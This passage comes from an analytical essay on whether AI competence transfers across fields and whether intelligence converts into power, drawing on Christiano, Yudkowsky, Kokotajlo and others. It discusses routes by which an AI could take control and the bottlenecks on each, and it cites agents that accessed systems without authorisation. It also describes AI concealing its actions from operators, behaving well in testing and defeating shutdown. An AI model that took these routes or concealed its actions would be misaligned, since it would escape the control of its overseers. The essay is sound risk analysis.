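The shares aren't strictly comparable, because they depend on the number of tests and how much the models differ. Ranking also gives a tiny lead the same weight as a large one, which magnifies small disagreements between tests. But even 25% is well above the 4% that each of 28 unrelated tests would contribute.

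Two more studies report figures in the same range as most of these. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for a set of frontier models, and its other figures imply that it used 12 tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, although up to three factors stood out from random noise. Some tests reflect the common factor more than others. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), the common factor explained nearly all the differences between models on two broad mixtures of questions, but much less of the differences in mathematics, multi-step reasoning and following instructions.

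The results also depend on which models are compared. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a single factor dominates when the models range from small to large, and that other dimensions become visible among the strongest. Similarly, height matters a great deal for basketball in the general population but much less among professional players, who are nearly all tall. In a race between leading AI projects, the relevant differences are those among the strongest models.

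### Size, date and shared training

Krakauer found that a model's release date alone accounted for 47 to 72% of the variation in scores on each benchmark. After he removed the trend over time, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71, and the first factor's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77%. The general factor therefore comes partly from newer models being better at everything, but most of it remained after he removed that trend.

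He also reported signs that the factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, after the arrival of systems that reason at length before answering. The later group contained only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor.

Another of his arguments is weaker than it looks. When he subtracted the general factor from the scores, the remaining correlations were mostly negative, which he took as a sign of underlying specialised abilities. But subtracting a factor that weights five tests almost equally makes the remainders add up to about zero, so even if only noise were left, their average correlation would be around −0.25, close to the −0.24 he found.

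When Kearns controlled for model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values set in training), the average rank correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He concluded that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. In his preferred analysis, which includes size, the dominant factor splits into three smaller ones. But it splits in nearly the same way when he rescales the scores and leaves size out, so the split doesn't support his explanation. The fall in the correlations is better evidence, and it suggests that size explains only part of the pattern.

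Whatever remains after these corrections could be transfer, but it could also have other causes. Number of parameters and release date are crude measures of the effort put into a model. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one dimension may dominate because all language models share the same basic training in predicting text from the internet. A model that predicts text better will predict it better in every field the text covers.

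Epoch AI's author describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, developers do separate work for each ability because customers want models that can do many things. The first corresponds roughly to the strong version of transfer and the second to the weak one. The author counts the Claude pattern as a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models of the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The amount developers spend on specialised training data is better evidence. A company that could make its model better at accounting by improving its mathematics would have less reason to buy accounting exercises, though it might still buy them to speed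 up progress.

### Training in one field and testing in another

In 2025, several groups ran the experiment suggested by the invented table, giving models extra training in one field and measuring the effect in others. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

*Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that training models on either mathematics or programming improved their performance on the other. Training on code raised performance by 9.49% on code and 15.44% on mathematics. But training on mathematics, code or both did not help with tasks that depend heavily on knowledge, where performance changed by −0.27%. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) only partly supports these findings. Training on mathematics made models better at puzzles but often worse at coding.

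The result most favourable to transfer comes from *REASONING GYM* (2025), where training on algorithmic tasks raised algebra scores by 29.1% and geometry scores by 22.3%. Training on games barely improved performance on the games but raised algebra scores by 21.8%. However, these fields are similar, since they all involve problems with definite answers that careful step-by-step work helps to solve.

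*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, code and science gained from training in other fields, while logic, simulation and work with tables gained little. It attributes this to the models having already absorbed much mathematics, code and science from their original training text, which the extra training drew out. If so, part of what looks like transfer is a model learning to use competence it already had. This would still matter for takeover, because the web also contains a great deal about politics, war and computer security, but the extra training would not give a system skills that its original text didn't contain.

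Together, the experiments support transfer between related fields but show little evidence of it between distant ones. None of them tested anything like diplomacy or military planning, and training today's larger models for much longer could produce different results.

Epoch AI's author also suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for follow the general factor. This is difficult for outsiders, who don't know what was in the models' training data. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this test. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people, including Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. Across the three tests, the scores of ten models had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. For the picture version of Raven's matrices alone, the correlation was 0.09.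 With only ten models, the second figure could easily be wrong, but it suggests that a model's overall performance may be a poor guide to how well it does at an unfamiliar skill.

### Uneven ability

The same tests can be hard for different models, yet those models can be much better than people on some tests and much worse on others. A general factor ranks models against one another but doesn't show how they compare with people on each test. The best model could outperform every other model at everything and most mathematicians at mathematics, but do worse than a child on a picture puzzle.

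OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which consists of abstract puzzles. Yet leading models from about a year earlier did badly at simple tasks when the information came as pictures. In one of the tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted, the player opens boxes in search of hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that cannot contain one. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only pictures and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description, although the text contained no new information. People scored about 0.98 when they could see the history of their moves. They found it hard to remember which boxes they had opened, whereas the models made mistakes in using the history even though they had all of it in front of them.

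Open-ended research is a more important weak spot, since the argument for rapid self-improvement depends on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and separate money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

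According to their logs, the agents started from ideas much like the original authors' ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. They finished with more than half of their usage budget unused. The AI reviewers they consulted pointed out many of the flaws that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

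Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The researchers include Narayanan and Kapoor, who have long argued that AI will change society slowly. But the scores were so low that bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, and the team released the reviews and the materials from one project so that others can judge. The team's finding is also compatible with Claude's good results on single research decisions at Anthropic, because choosing well at one point is easier than noticing on the third day that a project needs to start again.

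AI's competence can be uneven even within a single field. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat skilled people at AI research tasks that a computer could score, such as speeding up the training of a small model. Programming is similarly uneven. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI works alone for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long. By July 2026 the best model had scored 56%, even though AI was already writing most of the new code at Anthropic.

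### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that people should expect this unevenness to continue. They call human-like thinking "familiar intelligence" and AI's kind "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence combines abilities far above human level with errors few people would make, sometimes within the same field.

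They criticize the common picture of AI progress as a climb from narrow AI, which does one thing well, through human-level general AI to superintelligence. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they object that reducing many abilities to one scale requires arbitrary weights. They also consider the human level a poor marker of progress. People treated chess as a peak of human intellect until machines mastered it. They see no good reason to measure generality by what humans find easy. A system with a different construction and history from ours will have different strengths and blind spots, so it may never pass through a stage at which it is like a person overall. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they build on, warns that anyone who waits for such a stage as a sign that superintelligence is near may be caught off guard.

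*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that equal steps on Epoch's index of progress need not be equal steps in ability, because the steps, like IQ points, depend on modelling assumptions.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that sceptics can't dismiss an AI system because of one silly mistake. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, but people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they lack intelligence. They also argue that enthusiasts can't treat one excellent result, such as a high IQ score, as proof of broad ability.

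Their case against superintelligence is unconvincing. They think an AI that excels in some areas and falls short in others is much more likely than one that beats people at nearly everything, and that people will probably keep some advantages as long as they are built differently from machines. But chess engines work very differently from human players, and people no longer do better at any part of the game. A different design explains why a system's weaknesses are in unexpected places, but it doesn't set a minimum size for those weaknesses.

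### How quickly the gaps close

Defenders of the strong version can reply that today's gaps are temporary. AI can now do much of what it could not do in 2023. AI forecasters went from far behind a team of professionals to roughly level with them in under a year. Kirgis and colleagues themselves plan to repeat their experiment with newer models.

How the gaps closed matters as much as how fast. If developers closed them by collecting data and building exercises for each weak field, the record supports the weak version. Epoch AI's author thinks developers could keep improving on all benchmarks this way for as long as money and computing power allow, but that "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". From the outside, such general progress looks almost the same as transfer, but the difference would show in a field for which no developer had collected data or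 built exercises.

Companies and armies pay for AI with many of the skills needed to overthrow a government, including hacking, persuasion, logistics and long-term planning, though nobody openly pays to train an AI for that purpose. Under the weak version, AI systems could therefore acquire the necessary skills without any transfer between fields, with the skills either spread over many products or combined in one general model.

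An AI that was good enough at AI research might also close its own gaps by writing exercises and training itself on them. Its competence would then not need to carry over from one field to another, as long as it could learn new fields quickly. This could work well for hacking, because a system can practise on copies of real software and see at once whether an attack succeeded. It would work less well for politics. The value of practising in simulations would depend on how closely they resembled real people, while practising on real people would mean waiting for results and risking being noticed.

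## How intelligence becomes power

An AI system that had learned hacking, persuasion and long-term planning would still have no money, no soldiers and no legal right to give orders. Many writers on AI risk expect that it could acquire these things through conversion, the use of cognitive ability to gain control.

The belief that intelligence converts easily into power has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, AI gains influence because people hand work over to it when it does the work well. A system that drafts a ministry's budget every year will come to shape what the ministry spends, even if nobody intends it to. In the strong version, a system with few resources can use its intelligence to take control against the wishes of people who hold nearly all the money, weapons and public offices. The fast takeover scenario depends on the strong version unless people have already given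 the system a great deal of power.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" obscures the step from intelligence to power. They instead use "capability" for what an AI system can do and "power" for its ability to modify its environment. They expect capability to keep growing, and they want to use audits, monitoring and strict limits on what each system can access to keep capable systems from gaining power. Many people who fear superintelligence think such limits would fail, so they concentrate on giving AI aims that would be safe even if it became powerful.

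Narayanan and Kapoor, like Vinding, think that knowledge, tools and organisation made humans powerful enough to alter the planet's climate, while human biology barely changed. They add that human intelligence includes the other intelligences people use, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. According to a blog post by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they predict that people and organisations will keep control and that a growing share of human work will consist of working with AI and controlling it.

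The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that turning intelligence into power is hard. A plough adds to the farmer's power because it can do nothing without the farmer. An AI agent can itself use tools, hire people and give instructions, so its abilities add to its owner's power only while the owner stays in charge. The two sides dispute whether the owner would stay in charge.

### Four routes and their bottlenecks

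Bostrom listed several "cognitive superpowers" that could bring an AI control, including hacking, technology research, economic productivity and social manipulation. Barak and Edelman reply that the first three are the skills of engineers, scientists and middle managers, who don't usually run the organisations that employ them. This describes employees fairly, but an AI system might not remain an employee. Each route to power also has a bottleneck that skill alone doesn't remove.

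The bottleneck for new technology is production. The Manhattan Project needed uranium plants, reactors and more than a hundred thousand workers as well as physicists. An AI that designed a new weapon would need people or machines to build it, and some of the people might question the weapon's purpose. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, thinks a takeover might not require new physical technology, because better software for existing drones, missile defences and military intelligence could be enough. The AI would then not need factories, but it would have to get the consent of the army that owns the drones or find a way around it.

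Money takes time to grow and depends on other people's cooperation. An AI that began with $1 million and earned 10% a month, a return that no large fund has sustained, would need about twelve years to reach $1 trillion. If it doubled its money every month, it would in theory get there in 20 months, but a large trader soon runs out of profitable trades because its own orders move prices. Money is also useful only while banks, courts and sellers recognise the buyer's ownership, and a government can freeze an account much faster than anyone can earn a fortune.

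Gaining power through persuasion depends on lasting trust. AI has out-persuaded experts in text conversations, but most of the effect on people's opinions faded within months. The AI Futures Project argues that people may underestimate how persuasive anyone can be, since someone who knew only their own village could not have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. But Reagan also needed a party, donors and an election to become president, and he had to leave office after two terms. *AI is not normal technology* says that evidence has refuted, or soon will refute, Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion. Even if that is right about persuasion, someone who wanted control would need people to keep obeying after their friends, employers and newspapers had told them to stop.

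An AI can gain access to computer systems without building a factory or getting anyone's consent, and it can try many targets at once. Keeping that access after the owners find out is harder. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had entered real organisations' computer systems without authorisation during tests. These incidents show that agents can get into systems nobody meant to open to them, and that their developers may learn of it only afterwards. They are much weaker evidence that an AI could keep control, because the developers could switch off the computers the agents ran on and the victims could lock the agents out once they knew. To keep control, an AI would have to overcome both responses.

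The AI Futures Project compares defending against a hostile superintelligence with defending against Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. A password good enough to stop ordinary criminals won't stop Mossad. This is a good warning against relying on everyday security, but Mossad has a state behind it, with money, laboratories, trained agents and a country they can return to. The comparison therefore assumes that the AI already has the resources it is supposed to gain by converting intelligence into power.

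An AI could use one route to power to get past a bottleneck in another. Stolen money could pay for a factory, and a persuasive system could recruit an official to protect it. Each added route would involve more people and leave more records for investigators to find.

### Humans and other species

Bostrom's comparison of people with gorillas supports the idea that intelligence becomes power only if people got most of their power from individual brains rather than accumulated culture. Barak and Edelman think that the human talent for passing on knowledge may matter more than the difference in intelligence between a person and a chimpanzee. They say that Newton need not have been cleverer than Archimedes to achieve more, because he lived later and could build on more discoveries. They compare this with a result in computer science that a simple computer past a certain threshold can run any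 program a more complicated one can, given enough memory and time. Beyond that threshold, total resources matter more than the sophistication of each part. They suggest that language took humanity past a similar threshold and that individual intelligence has not been the bottleneck since.

Grace makes a similar argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle to fetch water from across a river, while Bob can order drinks from across an ocean. Much of what Bob uses came from the intelligence of millions of other people. Grace also points out that elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them.

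But culture can't be the whole explanation. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to read or discuss physics, so human culture depends on human brains. Hunters with stone tools also spread to every continent except Antarctica, and many researchers think they helped wipe out some of the largest animals. Brains and culture worked together, and the comparison with other species can't show how much each contributed.

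The cultural explanation is also only partly reassuring. A language model starts with much of humanity's written knowledge, and its developers can copy whatever one system learns into thousands of others. Large numbers of AI systems might therefore accumulate discoveries faster than people do. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, bases an argument that AI could take over on the number of systems. This is a different danger from one system that suddenly out-thinks everybody. People could also learn from AI in a way that gorillas could not learn from people. Barak and Edelman note that undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, although humanity took thousands of years to discover it. Much would depend on whether AI systems shared their discoveries with people or kept them secret.

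### Small forces that conquered empires

Past conquests give some support to the idea that a small group can seize control without first becoming stronger than everyone else. Kokotajlo's examples are Cortés and Pizarro, whom Grace's readers also discussed, and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and took the Aztec capital in 1521. Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the emperor and ruled through him for months. Afonso usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and by 1513 he had carried out a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

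Kokotajlo thinks technology was only part of the reason the conquerors succeeded. The Spaniards had steel armour, horses and guns, but they were few and had limited gunpowder. Some of Afonso's opponents had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home, so he also credits the conquerors with better strategy and diplomacy. He concludes that an AI somewhat better than its rivals could take over without godlike technology.

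Kokotajlo's readers, like Grace's, objected that disease explained much of the conquistadors' success. He replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken their emperor hostage, and that it killed his allies as well as his enemies. Plague played no part in Afonso's victories. Kokotajlo also argued that even if disease had cut an empire's strength by 90%, the Spaniards would still have been greatly outnumbered. His critics answered that an empire that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, leaving the survivors unable to fight as an army. Pizarro's success is the weakest of the three as evidence about skill, because the Incas were suffering both civil war and plague when he arrived.

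Local allies matter even more. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The conquest was largely a revolt by peoples who resented Aztec rule, with a small foreign force at its centre. Kokotajlo accepts this, so he imagines one human faction with AI advisers defeating another, rather than robots fighting humans. The advisers then gradually become the real rulers.

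The conquerors also wrote much of the evidence about their own cunning. In *The Aztec Empire*, an essay in an undergraduate history journal, Gardiner points out that Spanish letters and memoirs presented the invasion as a just war and native people as childlike. Their accounts of naive rulers falling for clever tricks therefore deserve some suspicion. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that he had since read history books and had not changed his overall opinion.

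The larger difficulty is that Kokotajlo's own explanation relies on experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been building forts around Africa for decades. Nobody has shown that any of these conquerors was more intelligent than the Aztec, Inca or Indian Ocean rulers. Kokotajlo acknowledges that no AI would have experience of taking over the world and suggests that higher intelligence might substitute for that experience. He may be right, but his suggestion assumes the strong version of conversion, which the conquests don't independently support.

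The conquests also took a long time to secure. Spain needed about forty years to gain full control of Peru, while reinforcements and settlers kept arriving and disease kept killing the population. One reader asked why small, capable organisations don't take over countries now, and suggested that leading states would punish them. The Aztecs had no outside powers to help them, and no warning from anyone who had seen the same tactics.

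### What leaders' test scores show

If intelligence turned easily into power, the people at the top of companies and governments should be exceptionally intelligent. Sweden has unusually good data on this because military service was compulsory for men. The army tested about 90% of the men born between 1951 and 1980, usually when they were 18. It scored their reasoning from 1 to 9, and men who scored at least 5 also received a leadership score on the same scale after an interview with a psychologist. A score of 5 is average, and each point is half a standard deviation.

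*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked these scores to records on about 50,000 elected politicians and to the whole population's jobs and incomes. The table gives the average scores for several occupations in 2011.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Average earnings (thousand kronor a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
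| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman use the cognitive scores to argue that strategic jobs reward intelligence less than technical ones. Heads of large firms score 6.7, about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors score 7.4 and earn a third as much. If processing information quickly were the key to running a company or a country, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of the population.

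Intelligence helps people rise in Swedish politics, though the people at the top are far from the most intelligent in the country. In pooled data from six elections, Dal Bó and colleagues find that average cognitive scores rise from 5.6 for unsuccessful council candidates to 6.0 for councillors, 6.4 for mayors and 6.7 for members of parliament. Politicians also score well above their own brothers, so family background doesn't explain most of the difference.

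*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) found much the same among chief executives. It used military data on 1.3 million men, of whom 26,000 ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. He was in the top 5% on a combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability (traits such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility) and height. But more than 100 times as many managers had a better combination than he did and never ran a large company. The three traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies received. Adams and colleagues write that the traits appear "necessary but not sufficient for making it to the top".

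These studies show who gets the jobs, not how much intelligence helps in doing them. Medical schools select students largely by academic results, so doctors' high scores partly reflect the entrance requirements. Boards and voters look for other qualities and may overlook some very able people. Barak and Edelman doubt that companies could be making this mistake on a large scale, since they pay their chief executives so much. But Adams and colleagues also found that pay rose with the traits in a nearly straight line, with no clear sign that extra ability stopped being useful.

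The studies also provide little evidence about the effects of an intelligence gap much larger than any between two people. Some people walk twice as fast as others, but this has little influence on where they work. Trains and cars, which go ten or twenty times as fast as a walker, changed where millions of people could work, and comparing walkers would not have revealed this. The Swedish test doesn't distinguish among the top 4%, who all score 9. Even the cleverest people cannot think a hundred times as fast as others or make a thousand copies of themselves.

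The same gap in the evidence weakens the case for the strong version, because the modest advantages of clever people don't show that an enormous advantage would bring control. Grace remarked that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Among humans, at least, money, allies and official positions seem to matter more than raw ability.

### People who have AI too

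Barak and Edelman think comparisons between AI and unaided people are misleading. They see the contest as one between AI systems with long-term goals, which a takeover would require, and people assisted by AI systems with short-term goals, whose work others can check when it is finished. They imagine two firms, one run by a person with AI engineers and advisers and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage, because both firms would have excellent engineers and extra intelligence helps least with long-term strategy.

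On this argument, AI can take control only if it is stronger than future people who have powerful AI of their own. Those people could use AI to write software with mathematical proofs that it is secure, closing off one of the routes to power. Grace calls the human level "a moving target" because AI also makes people more capable. An AI that made art would have seemed very fast compared with an artist in 2015, but much less so compared with an artist in 2022 who used an image generator.

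The argument depends on the two sides having AI of similar quality. In the fast takeover scenario, the leading system improves so quickly that everyone else has only older tools. Short-term AI would then help people no more than an older chess engine would help against the latest one. If several companies have comparable systems, the argument is much stronger, because other people can buy or build the help they need.

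People also have to be able to trust their AI assistants. Barak and Edelman say that systems with only short-term goals cannot, by design, want to take over the world. They acknowledge in a footnote that training on short tasks might accidentally produce long-term goals, but they think it would be easier to prevent this than to make a system with long-term goals safe. But if the main AI companies trained their systems in similar ways, the assistants might share the faults of the system they were supposed to guard against.

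Barak and Edelman also expected long-term systems to be hard to train. If every step of a plan has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a ten-step plan succeeds about 60% of the time and a hundred-step plan about 0.6%. A system that learns only from the final result would have almost no successes to learn from. AI agents can now work alone on a program for weeks, so long tasks have become less of an obstacle. But writing a program that people can test is still a short-term task in Barak and Edelman's sense, however long it takes, so better programming agents don't yet show that AI can learn to run a decade-long strategy.

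Speed is a harder problem for the human side. People cannot approve each response to a network attack that takes seconds, so they may have to let their AI decide. A company whose rival delegates decisions to AI may feel pressure to do the same. Even if people win the contest, they could do so by giving their own AI most of the control.

### Control that people hand over

Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would trust an AI chief executive whose strategy nobody could explain. But an AI might make a company's big decisions without being appointed to the job. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan has described a future in which human chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. The paper questions how this fits with calling AI a normal technology. Narayanan could answer that the executives would still be responsible and could ignore the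 advice. That would be true at first, but it would matter less if they no longer understood the business well enough to disagree.

The AI Futures Project thinks this process has already begun, and that the least cautious organisations will set its pace. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. These figures measure use, which is much less than control, since a doctor who asks whether a treatment plan has any obvious problems still decides what to prescribe. The surveys support the first half of the weak version, that people hand over work, but don't show how much influence AI gains as a result.

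AI systems can also gain influence without seeking it. In April 2025, journalists noticed that the tariffs President Trump had announced resembled what four popular AI models suggested when asked how to calculate a tariff policy. The government denied having used AI, and nobody has proved that it did. If officials do take such advice, rival AI products that give the same answer could push a government in one direction without coordinating.

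## What slow-takeoff arguments assume

People hand over control in this way over years, which fits accounts where AI improves gradually. Paul Christiano wrote two of the best known. *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) is about how the world economy would grow as AI approached and passed human ability, and *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways people could lose control. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) gives a numerical model of the gradual account.

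Three other arguments leave the speed of takeoff open and don't rely on an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks the case for AI risk into six premises. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) bases its argument on the number of AI systems. *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), a post on José Luis Ricón's blog Nintil, deliberately leaves out self-improvement to see how much danger remains.

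Several of these writers hold beliefs about intelligence that their arguments don't depend on. The table covers only the beliefs an argument requires, and "none" means that the argument still works if the belief is false.

| Argument | Reinvestment returns | Task returns | Transfer | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, *Takeoff Speeds* | Weak | Weak | Weak | None |
| *What failure looks like*, gradual loss of control | None | Weak | Weak | Weak |
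| *What failure looks like*, sudden breakdown | None | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Davidson | Weak | Weak | Close to strong | None |
| Carlsmith | None | Slightly more than weak | Weak | Weak if AI already runs much of the economy, otherwise strong |
| Karnofsky | None | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Nintil | None | Weak | Weak | Strong |

### Growth in a slow takeoff

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that writers on takeoff rarely define the term precisely. Christiano offered a measurable test, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

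World output grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. In the shortest case the definition allows, a one-year doubling immediately follows a four-year doubling, and the world economy quadruples in five years. If successive doublings take eight years, four, two and one, the economy becomes 16 times as large in 15 years, and half of the final output is added in the last year.

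A slow takeoff still ends in growth far beyond anything in economic history, but the economy spends time at intermediate growth rates first. In a fast takeoff, Christiano wrote, growth would go from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. At 3,000% a year, output doubles about every ten weeks. In a later discussion, he gave about a 30% chance that takeoff would be fast by his definition.

Growth this fast requires AI and machines to do nearly all work, including making more AI and machines. The economy can get there by investing its growing output in chips, power stations and robots, so Christiano's argument needs only the weak version of reinvestment returns. Martin and Eth read him as also expecting an intelligence explosion, but his argument about growth doesn't require one.

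In 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay, then discussed it with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky expected output to grow by about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, so the 3,000% stage would never come. He thought laws and bureaucracy would keep AI's abilities from showing up in economic statistics. For example, scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay comes from procedures. AI that could build houses would add little to output where the law prevents people from building them.

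His objection exposes a weakness in the definition. Suppose AI improves smoothly for ten years while regulators keep it out of most industries, and then it seizes control. Christiano's test would count this as a fast takeoff, even though AI's abilities never jumped. World output measures how much people use AI, which may not match how dangerous AI is.

### A slightly weaker AI

Christiano's main argument for a slow takeoff assumes that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. It also assumes that the slightly worse one would change the world almost as much, with growth almost as fast and military abilities almost as great. In support, he argued that if a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier another company could have raised half as much to train one that only transformed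 it, and made enormous profits for six months.

The second premise is that a small difference in ability makes only a small difference to results. Someone could accept even the strong version of task returns and reject this premise, because returns can be very high and still arrive all at once when ability crosses a threshold.

Yudkowsky thought that such thresholds were common. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that people have, but they don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He knew of no earlier company that had 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and grew to a tenth of its value. His most worrying example was concealment. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to behave well and wait, while one that can hide everything can act, so a slight improvement in its ability would completely change its behaviour.

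In the essay itself, Christiano argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for being useful, so a useful ability could go undeveloped until it happened to arise in humans. AI developers look for usefulness from the start and will try to build in general ability as soon as it is worthwhile. Yudkowsky replied that humans still show what is possible, because a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain, selected for making hand axes and outwitting rivals, also made it possible to build nuclear reactors.

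The two largely agree that competence can carry over from one field to many others. Christiano even thought developers could already build an AI that would keep learning without limit, though too slowly to be worth the trouble. They disagree about whether wide competence arrives gradually. Christiano's conclusion needs only the weak version of transfer, since AI could double world output through many systems trained separately for different jobs.

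Progress since then looks more like Christiano's picture. Language models write much of the code at AI companies but still fail at open-ended research, so partly general AI has become very useful before fully general AI exists. Yudkowsky could reply that the threshold is still ahead, and the concealment example shows how that could be true even if commercial progress stays smooth.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, expecting AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a nuclear reactor, where a chain reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 but grows at 1.001. This comparison is less convincing for AI research, because a round of research takes months and a round of fission takes a fraction of a second. In the economists' model of research, if the first doubling of software quality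 takes six months, the second takes 6.2 months with an r of 0.95 and 5.8 months with an r of 1.05. By the tenth doubling, the times are 8.3 and 4.5 months, but that difference takes more than four years to develop. It could appear much sooner if r rose steeply as AI improved.

### Two ways of losing control

Christiano opened *What failure looks like* by rejecting the usual image of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He described two alternatives, which he called "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

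The whimper scenario starts from the fact that machine learning needs a measurable signal to train on, so it helps people more with goals they can measure than with goals they can't. Suppose a health ministry uses AI to reduce recorded waiting times. The AI may get patients treated sooner, or it may find ways to keep them off the list. If hospitals, police forces and companies all work like this, recorded results keep improving while the things people care about get worse. People find it harder to correct the systems as they understand less of what the systems do.

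This account assumes only the weak version of task returns and, because people themselves hand over the decisions, only the weak version of conversion. It doesn't assume that AI improves AI. It also relies on a limit to transfer, because part of the problem is that skill at reaching measurable targets doesn't bring equal success at goals nobody can measure.

Barak and Edelman argue that AI adds little to long-term strategy. This is one of the better objections to the fast takeover scenario, but it does little against Christiano's "whimper" scenario, in which nobody, including the AI, has to be good at long-term planning. A critic would do better to question whether people would leave bad measures in place. Governments and companies have often dropped targets that employees learned to game, although they did so while people still ran the organisations and could see what was going wrong.

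The sudden failure Christiano describes depends on what training happens to produce. He compared machine learning to competitive economies and natural ecosystems, which can give rise to patterns that expand their own influence without anyone designing them to. A system that seeks influence has a reason to behave well during testing, so training may favour it just as it would favour a system that simply tries to help. Over years, people would give such systems work throughout the economy. Many of them could stop cooperating at once during a crisis.

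This ending is as sudden as the decisive strike in the fast takeover scenario, but it requires less intelligence. People have already put the systems in charge of factories, networks and perhaps weapons, so they do not start from a laboratory with no money or authority. The weak version of conversion explains how they gained this control. To keep it, they would also have to defeat attempts to shut them down, and how hard this is depends on how much people have handed over. The systems must also understand their situation well enough to know that behaving well benefits them, even in circumstances that training did not cover. Developers could give them that understanding by training them on most fields of work, which is the weak version of transfer.

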